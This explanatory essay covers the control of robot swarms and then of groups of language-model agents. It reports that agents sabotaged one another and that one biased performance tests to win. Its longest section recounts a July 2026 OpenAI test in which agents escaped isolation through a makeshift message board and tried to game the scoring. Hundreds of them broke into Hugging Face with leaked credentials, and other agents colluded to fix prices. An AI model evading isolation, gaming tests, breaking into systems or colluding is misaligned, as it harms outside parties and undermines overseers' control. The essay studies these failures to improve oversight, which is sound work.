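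| Drifting, but drawn towards the average | 2x_i − 1.5(x_i − x̄) | 1 | More than 1 |
| Steady, independent | 0.5x_i | 0 | 0 |
| Steady, but copying the average | 0.5x_i + 1.5x̄ | 1 | More than 1 |
| Steady, but driven away from the average | 0.5x_i + 1.5(x_i − x̄) | 999 | More than 999 |

When drifting agents are drawn towards their average position, the differences between them halve at each step and only the average still doubles. The operator can then correct the error by sending the same command to every agent. That command could not stabilise agents that drift independently, even if the operator knew every position, because the differences between them would keep doubling.

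Coupling makes control harder if the agents would have been steady alone. Agents that copy the average follow the same equation as drifting agents that are drawn towards it, since both formulas simplify to 0.5x_i + 1.5x̄. Whether the coupling helps or harms the operator therefore depends on what the agents would do without it. Strong coupling can also make a group slower to respond. *Excess of Social Behavior Reduces the Capacity to Respond to Perturbations* (2015) reports this effect in models of swarms, and it matters here because an operator's push is also a perturbation.

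The minimum rate only keeps errors from growing without limit. According to *Anytime Reliable Codes for Stabilizing Plants over Erasure Channels* (2011), a system running close to that rate may perform unacceptably, because gathering measurements into efficient messages causes delay. The theorem also requires no information if every mode is stable, although noise may still keep the agents away from where the operator wants them.

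Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, fill this gap. They prove that a controller needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would rise if control stopped. One of their examples is a bit that flips at random at rate γ. To keep it in the right state for a share ρ of the time, the controller needs at least

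(2ρ − 1)·γ·log₂[ρ/(1 − ρ)] bits per unit of time

Suppose each robot in a swarm switches between a right and a wrong mode once a minute on average. Keeping one robot in the right mode 70 per cent of the time takes at least 0.49 bits of information a minute. The minimum rises to 2.5 bits for 90 per cent and 6.5 bits for 99 per cent. With 1,000 independent robots, going from 90 to 99 per cent raises the minimum from about 2,500 to 6,500 bits a minute.

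Looser goals can require very little information. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria steer towards food using roughly a hundredth of a bit per second. That is enough because a bacterium only has to drift in the right direction on average.

### When waiting beats acting

Even an operator with enough information can act at the wrong time. A robot working alone usually does worse the longer its operator ignores it, but a swarm may need time to settle after each command. *Neglect benevolence* is when a swarm does better if the operator waits a while before commanding it than if the operator does so at once.

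Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a field with 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it together. Each robot read the operator's heading with some error, then corrected it by averaging its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds. Each new command brought the errors back. Everyone did the task with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display predicting the robots' positions.

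| Condition | Targets found | Heading commands | Connectivity of the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 27.81 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.71 | 17.76 | 0.111 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.86 | 18.86 | 0.116 |

People who had to wait for results gave fewer commands, and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence, but the support is indirect because the people with the delay found fewer targets. The predictive display removed most of that loss.

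Two years later, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* that the effect exists in a class of linear systems. To see how it can arise, suppose robots are spreading out from a spacing of 1 metre towards 9 metres, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each second, when the operator decides that 5 metres would be better. The spacing takes 36 seconds to come within 10 centimetres of 5 metres if the operator sends the new command at once, but only 13 seconds in all if the operator waits 7 seconds first. The robots move faster when their target is further away, so the old command brings them close to the new spacing sooner.

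*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) points out that finding the best moment to give a command means working out how long the swarm would take to settle for each possible moment. People can learn to come close without calculating it. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (2015) that practice helped, and that displays showing how far the robots had come towards agreement could improve performance.

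### What the display should leave out

Showing an operator more detail does not always help. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) describes five online games in which players steered simulated robots, with more than 11,000 sessions recorded. In one game, players had to push a block to a goal using 100 robots that all received the same command. Some players saw every robot. Others saw only the swarm's average position, the average with an ellipse showing the spread, or an outline around the outermost robots.

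Players who saw the average and the ellipse finished fastest, followed by those who saw only the average. Players who saw every robot came third, although their display provided 200 numbers instead of two or three. Early testers found 100 moving robots overwhelming. Players who saw the outline were slowest, probably because one robot stuck behind an obstacle stretched the outline and hid where the rest were.

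The average suited this task because the players' commands moved all the robots together. In another game, players had to put between one and ten robots in particular places, and the time they took rose roughly in proportion to the number of robots. A summary would have been little use there because each robot's position mattered. A display should therefore show the group at the level of detail at which the operator can act on it.

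The researchers recorded only games that players completed, so a display that made many people give up could look better than it was. A display of averages also hides individual faults. If one robot in 100 is 50 metres off course, the average moves by only half a metre.

### One commander and a hundred robots

An older way to estimate how many robots one person can manage is to divide the time a robot can work alone by the time it takes to instruct it. Becker and colleagues describe a study by Olsen and Wood in which adding robots to a simulated search brought diminishing returns beyond about eight. If each robot takes 10 seconds to instruct, one person can manage 100 only if each can work alone for about 17 minutes.

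*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The study followed two trained commanders in November 2021, during the last field exercise of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Working one at a time in virtual reality, the commanders sent ground vehicles and drones to search a mock town and secure a target.

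The commanders chose tactics, such as surveying a building, rather than steering the vehicles. A central program called the dispatcher picked suitable vehicles nearby, which planned their own routes. Drones with low batteries could automatically swap places with others. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. One person could direct 100 robots because software made most of the decisions about individual robots. The dispatcher makes this swarm more centralised than a flock or an ant colony.

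The researchers estimated the commanders' workload from body measurements, speech and a model of visual demands. Only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates counted as overload. This is good evidence that the workload was bearable, but weaker evidence that the commanders knew what their robots were doing. Vehicles lost contact whenever something blocked their line of sight to the base station, and a commander who did not notice a fault would have had less work to do.

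Newer trials have not clearly raised the number of drones one operator can control. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration video with ten quadcopters, close to the old estimate of eight. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports 2026 flight trials of a system meant to let a single operator control drones that work together.

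### Handing supervision to a program

The dispatcher increases what an operator can handle by turning a few large-scale choices into many small ones. A program can also monitor the operator's commands and limit the harmful ones. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) tested such a moderator on 100 simulated robots that chose a site much as honeybees do. Operators could place beacons to attract the robots, but the moderator let only one to five robots follow a beacon in any direction until some returned with a report.

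Depending on the trial, the operator's map was accurate, left out the best site or gave wrong values for most sites. Ashcraft and colleagues first tried the moderator on two simulated operators, one that always trusted its map and one that corrected it using the robots' reports. They then tested 36 people. The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site.

| Operator | Up to eight beacons | One beacon | One beacon, with moderator |
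|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, trusts its map | 30 of 90 (33%) | 31 of 90 (34%) | 47 of 90 (52%) |
| Simulated, corrects its map | 41 of 90 (46%) | 38 of 90 (42%) | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| People | 25 of 36 (69%) | 22 of 36 (61%) | 18 of 36 (50%) |

The moderator helped both simulated operators, but people did worst with it, although the overall difference for people could be due to chance. The moderator was meant for situations like those in which the map showed wrong values. In those trials, people chose the best site in 11 of 12 with eight beacons but only 5 of 12 with the moderator, a statistically significant difference.

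People with eight beacons had used them to explore and check the map, so the moderator restricted useful exploration along with mistakes. It also left some people with too little influence to break a tie between two similar sites. Even so, people with the moderator did better than the swarm alone, which found the best site 34 per cent of the time. The experiment covers one moderator and one task, so it is not evidence against automated supervision in general, but it shows that a supervisor can pass its tests and then fail because the people it works with behave differently from the designer's model of them.

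Someone therefore has to check the supervisory program, and its own reports are a poor guide to how well it is working. Suppose 10 robots out of 1,000 are faulty, and the program flags 95 per cent of the faulty ones and 1 per cent of the others. The operator has to inspect only about 19 robots. If the program deteriorates until it misses half the faults, it flags about 15, a drop that could easily happen by chance. If the operator then inspects 100 of the unflagged robots at random, the probability of finding at least one of the five missed faults is only about 41 per cent.

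A second program could check the first, but it might miss the same faults, especially if it relies on the same sensors. If robots monitor their neighbours, as the Kilobots do, the operator doesn't depend on one central program but still has to find out whether the monitoring works. An easier check is to plant faults. If the operator secretly disables 20 robots, a working program should flag about 19 of them and a deteriorated one about 10. This measures the program well, but only for the kinds of fault that someone has thought of planting.

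## How large groups of language-model agents organise themselves, and what their operators could do

Groups of language-model agents are even harder to supervise, because they sometimes invent their own ways of working, including roles, chains of command and rules. Controlled studies show some of this on a small scale. In July 2026 it happened by accident among more than a thousand agents at OpenAI.

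### Roles that nobody assigned

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared several ways of deciding which agent does what, running more than 25,000 tasks with groups of 4 to 256 agents. Another language model graded the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The table shows the grades for groups of eight agents running on GPT-4.1 mini.

| Arrangement | What an agent knows when it chooses its part | Grade |
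|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The role that one agent has assigned to it | 0.640 |
| Sequential | The finished work of the agents before it | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | What the other agents say they intend to do | 0.510 |
| Shared | Which roles the agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

The best arrangement fixed the order in which agents worked and let them decide everything else. Each agent read what the others had produced, then picked a role or chose not to take part, much as a termite responds to the half-built structure in front of it. Agents that all chose at once tended to duplicate one another's roles. Working in sequence is slower, though, because the hundredth agent has to wait for the 99 before it.

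Choosing their own roles helped only the stronger models. In a separate comparison with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly better when agents chose their roles than when roles were fixed (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 scored worse (0.519 against 0.574).

The roles did not last. Groups of eight agents invented new role names for each task and used 5,006 different ones across the experiments. This count probably overstates how much the agents' work changed, because two names can describe the same job. Roles did persist in another version, in which agents built up records of their skills and received work that matched them.

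In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agents settled into a stable division of labour. They simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds, with two families of six agents each and six agents without relatives. In each round, the agents discussed who should produce which of three goods, and then each decided how to divide its own labour. The score for how fixed the division of labour had become levelled off at 0.972 when the agents had similar skills and at 0.985 when their skills were complementary.

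Some of Ji and colleagues' agents also gained authority, which the researchers measured by how often others adopted their proposals. The agents that proposed the most had the most authority, whereas being rich or talkative made no consistent difference. This may be partly because an agent that makes more proposals gives the others more to adopt.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dochkina's free groups kept getting new tasks, while the villagers had the same three goods to produce in every round and a record of their relationships to build on. Gordon points out that ants, too, may repeat yesterday's task only because their situation hasn't changed. Changing the goods halfway through the simulation would show whether the villagers had become specialists or were just responding to a steady situation.

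The models themselves are a third source of differences. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put agents into group chats to plan a food delivery app or a festival. Each agent's instructions gave only its own nickname and the names of the others. Two language models labelled each of 13,786 messages for behaviours such as taking the lead, agreeing or giving technical detail.

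El Kandoussi compared the agents' profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two agents show the behaviours in the same proportions. For example, if one agent leads in 60 per cent of its messages and agrees in 20 per cent, and another does the reverse, their similarity is 0.6. The average was 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of copies of one model. Most of the variety therefore came from mixing models. Agents were more alike when they saw one another's real model names (0.77) or had no instructions (0.89).

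When the same models worked alone, only 4.2 per cent of messages showed any of the behaviours, compared with 64.3 per cent in groups. El Kandoussi concludes that the roles arise from interaction. That is partly true by definition, because an agent working alone has no other agent to lead or agree with.

One member of each mixed group was a discontinued model that returned only error messages. The other agents responded to its absence 13 times in 21 conversations. Eight times they only noted that it was missing, and five times they took over its work or shared it out. Dochkina reports a stronger recovery, in which groups of 32 agents regained their earlier quality within one round of losing a member, even a central one. Her large groups had plenty of spare capacity. With 256 agents, about 45 per cent sat idle, and the work was no better than with 64.

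### Measuring whether a group is more than its parts

Different roles alone do not make a team, since ten people doing unrelated jobs also have different roles. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) tests for *synergy*, information that the members carry jointly but none carries alone.

Suppose two agents each guess 5 or 6 at random, and an observer wants to know whether the guesses add up to 11. Seeing one guess does not help, because the chance that they add up to 11 is still one half. Seeing both gives the answer, so all the information is synergistic. If one agent always copied the other, seeing one guess would show the observer both, and the second would be redundant.

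Riedl's groups played a longer version of this game. Ten agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 55 and everyone guesses 5, the total is 50. If everyone then moves to 6, the total is 60, and the group can alternate between the two forever. To reach 55, some agents have to move while others stay; for example, five could guess 5 and five could guess 6.

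Riedl found signs of synergy across 600 games, whether agents had plain instructions, an invented personality, or a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Only the last group developed roles that stayed stable from round to round, but all three groups won about equally often. Riedl reports that performance improved when agents both shared a goal and made different contributions, so stable roles alone were not enough. An operator could use a measure of synergy to detect that supposedly separate agents are acting together, but not to tell whether their joint behaviour is useful or harmful.

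### Agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three agents with incompatible goals. All three ran on the same model, and each was told to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others, and only one version could be in use at a time.

Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. All the models soon treated the other agents as deliberate saboteurs and began sabotaging them in return. Agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own code as a rival's. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended either with one agent winning by force or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had first locked the others out.

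A truce among agents can still be bad for the people who instructed them. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for performance tests that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and when it won, the other two abandoned their instructions. They could instead have stopped and asked a human which language to use, as agents in many of the successful episodes did.

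An absence of conflict can be equally misleading, because the agents may simply be working separately. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. Groups using the oldest models proposed hundreds of changes that they never combined into one program. Groups using Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview combined most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still combined most changes. Assigning roles or naming a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

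### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many had exercises that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents later discussed.

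The agents got round their isolation by turning a software service they could all access into a message board. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of the safety lab Redwood Research reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the later attack ran on one unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

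The board began when one stuck agent asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, each of which made the board easier to notice and more useful to read. Another board had started about five hours before this one, but agents used it far less. As on the bridge with two equal branches, the more popular board was not necessarily better, though nobody has tested why agents preferred it.

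#### Coordinators and delegated work

About ten hours after the first message, an agent joined that had the same exercise as the board's founder. It had a much larger budget and could work for longer, so the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its own projects. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of which passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

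This coordinator was the most prominent, but it accounted for only about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Its share fell from around 20 per cent on 9 July to 5 per cent on 11 July as other coordinators became active. If an operator had removed it, most of the delegation would have continued.

#### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Agents also developed rules to avoid conflicts over shared files. They could name an owner for a file, use HOLD to tell others to wait, or use VETO to object to a plan. In one case, a file that a team depended on disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to the file. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the agent and took over the file again.

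The rules often worked less well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. At least 19 published keys for this, but one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

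Some rules had more than one inventor. When the board became too long to read conveniently, an agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first. The earliest clear case of copying came several hours after that.

#### Experiments at an agent's own expense

The agents tried to find out how the test was scored, and some of their experiments put at risk the exercise of the agent that ran them. Coordinators therefore appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. One volunteer tried something that could crash it permanently and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone on the board not to repeat the attempt, so the group could learn from a failure that an agent working alone would not have survived.

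Recruiters could be insistent. One told a reluctant agent that it had already lost its chance of passing, but that its experiment could "save hundreds". The agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the others and decided to go ahead with the experiment, although the investigators are not sure that it followed through.

Many volunteers thought the test would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen an answer they were not supposed to have, so by their own reasoning they were giving up little. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment planned to run it too, but decided the risk to its own exercise was too high and withdrew minutes before finishing.

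### How the attack spread

On 10 July, an agent found login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them on the board. The next morning, it found a way into some of the company's data. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents as active on the board in this period, and the share of them taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. About 700 agents joined in total.

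The rise looks like one of the cascades that Baumann and Starnini simulated, but the curve alone is not enough to show that it was one. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, had similar problems and read the same news. They might have switched at about the same time without influencing each other, just as identical ants can respond simultaneously to the same stimulus. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to show agents the same discovery while varying how many others were already pursuing it.

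The agents' stated reasons partly support the idea of a common response. The investigators had a program label the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons. The program labelled 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the others. The investigators did not check these labels in detail.

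Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called it "clearly unethical". Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

The attack could not have helped the agents. They expected the scoring program to reject correct answers reached by the wrong method, but OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method. Hundreds of agents kept working for days because of this mistaken belief.

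### What the investigation could have missed

The investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data, and the investigators think it may have made the agents seem better coordinated and less deceptive than they were. They saw no sign that it lied but cannot rule that out.

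OpenAI supplied the data, set the dates the investigation covered, and could remove confidential details from the report. OpenAI and the investigators chose the questions together. The investigators knew that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The 90 per cent figure describes only agents that were already using the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never appeared there. An agent picked at random from all those launched would have been much less likely to join the attack.

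Agents were already leaving notes for one another during training in May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident. OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official tool, and it thinks some of them extended this habit to channels they weren't supposed to use. Training then rewarded the results. Nobody planned the message board, but the agents already had a tendency to build one when the test began.

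### A swarm or a tribe

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) objects to calling these agents a swarm. He argues that members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as ants do to a scent, while members of a tribe share a culture. They copy their peers, which produces norms, and imitate those with prestige, which encourages sacrifice for the group. They also preserve what earlier members did, which produces institutions. Morris sees HOLD and VETO as norms, the risky experiments as sacrifice and the signatures as an institution.

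The strongest evidence for his view is that agents passed on knowledge and referred to precedents, whereas an ant cannot look up how its colony handled a similar case before. The founder left notes for its successor, and a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signatures.

Culture is harder to demonstrate among copies of one model, however. If two people with different upbringings use the same unusual rule, one has probably learned it from the other. Two copies of a model may think of the same rule independently, as seems to have happened with the mailboxes. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment independently named their copies of a project "mvp-game-loop". Morris's account of sacrifice also requires agents to follow those with prestige. The recruiters instead argued that the volunteers had nothing to lose. Nobody has tested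 whether the same argument would have worked less well coming from an unknown agent.

Models based on ants still explain part of what happened, since the board grew through stigmergy. But agents could read the whole board, so they were not simple in the sense of seeing only a small part of the group's activity. They also wrote to particular agents by name. A mean-field model replaces the other agents with their average, so it leaves out the difference between a coordinator's message and a stranger's.

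Morris says that a few compromised members can lead a swarm "off a cliff", but experiments on committed minorities show that even simple groups vary greatly in how easily they are led. Agents that check signatures should be harder to infiltrate than simple ones. If a group has coordinators, however, an operator can try to remove them. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. By early that day, all 11 of the agents identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Activity fell sharply, but some of the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Many ordinary members had stopped too, so it is unclear how much the loss of the coordinators mattered.

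### Separating the agents

The most direct measure is to remove whatever the agents share. In the shared-store experiment, giving each agent a private store ended coordination completely. At OpenAI, clearing a shared medium was not enough. When staff rebuilt the software service in early July, they erased an earlier message board without understanding its importance, but agents had built a new one by 8 July. After the incident, OpenAI removed the service from this research environment and began moving agents into more isolated virtual computers.

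Cotra told Axios that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents that still want to cheat will be much better at finding gaps in six months. An operator also has to recognise everything that agents could use as a shared medium. In July, agents exchanged most messages through one part of one service, but they also used other parts of it and outside websites.

Keeping agents separate also has a drawback, because coordination can be useful. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Agents working separately found 21, using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search, and excluding those, the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw.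 But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so an operator who banned the forum would have missed most of what the group found.

### Training agents to distrust one another

If agents ignored messages from unauthorised sources, a message board might have little effect. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with, and it is building training exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. The training is meant to prevent cases like that of the agent that dropped its objections when it read GO. OpenAI has not yet reported whether the training works.

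Instructions were only a small part of what passed between the agents. The investigators sorted the messages automatically, labelling about 37,000 as sharing information or ideas and about 3,800 as coordination. An agent that refuses every order from a stranger may still use a password the stranger has posted, so training would also have to cover what agents do with information. OpenAI plans exercises in which agents come across exposed passwords and have to stay within their original task.

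Too much distrust causes other failures. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. To do well, agents had to speak up against the apparent consensus and believe others who did.

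In another experiment, agents had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Here the weaker models were too trusting. Their choices got worse as the scout lied more often, falling to 62 per cent correct, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Making every agent more suspicious would help against the liar but make it harder to persuade a group that is wrong. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so an agent can resist a liar and still be open to correction.

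### Stopping everything at once

Operators can halt agents centrally without the agents' cooperation and without knowing how they communicate. Central halts have become much faster since the incident. OpenAI took until 23 July, four days after an alert exposed the agents' activity, to shut down all the work it knew of that used the research model's family. It found and stopped one more version on 29 July. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

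Most of the delay in July, however, came before anyone gave an order. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using one during an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover this came eight days later, on 19 July, so a 35-second halt would not have shortened that delay.

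The halt therefore depends on monitoring. OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning in these tests, and says that its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. A group could still grow in that time, since about 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour, or roughly 50 in half an hour. OpenAI eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically, which would remove the delay but would also let a false alarm stop legitimate work before anyone had checked it.

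Stopping the agents leaves their messages in place, as with an ant trail, so the agents that later rediscovered the board could start from what the earlier ones had learned.

### Rules for the shared environment

Anthropic argues that people cooperate partly because institutions, such as courts and reputations, penalise dishonesty. Agents have few equivalents, so it recommends designing environments that provide them. In one of its experiments, which had no such arrangement, agents competing to run jobs on a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on how to share the capacity, though it expects the result to depend on the model and its instructions.

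Some evidence suggests that a small rule can help. In Dochkina's tests, agents' written solutions earned grades 44 per cent higher when the agents took turns than when they all chose at once. She proposes a constitution for groups of agents in which humans alone set the mission and values, humans approve standards that the agents may suggest, and agents manage the details of their own coordination. Nobody has tested this constitution on a working group, and the grades do not show that it would restrain agents that tried to break the rules.

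Agents may also follow a rule but defeat its purpose. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began fixing prices almost immediately. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The designer could not remove the listings too, because a market cannot work without public prices.

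Rules of this kind govern only agents that stay inside the environment, and the July agents spent much of their effort getting out. Cotra told Axios that AI developers, researchers and governments should instead agree on minimum standards for the companies, enforced uniformly, so that models no longer have a motive to cheat on tests. Inspectors would need a way to measure that motive. The July agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scoring program, but later models might not.
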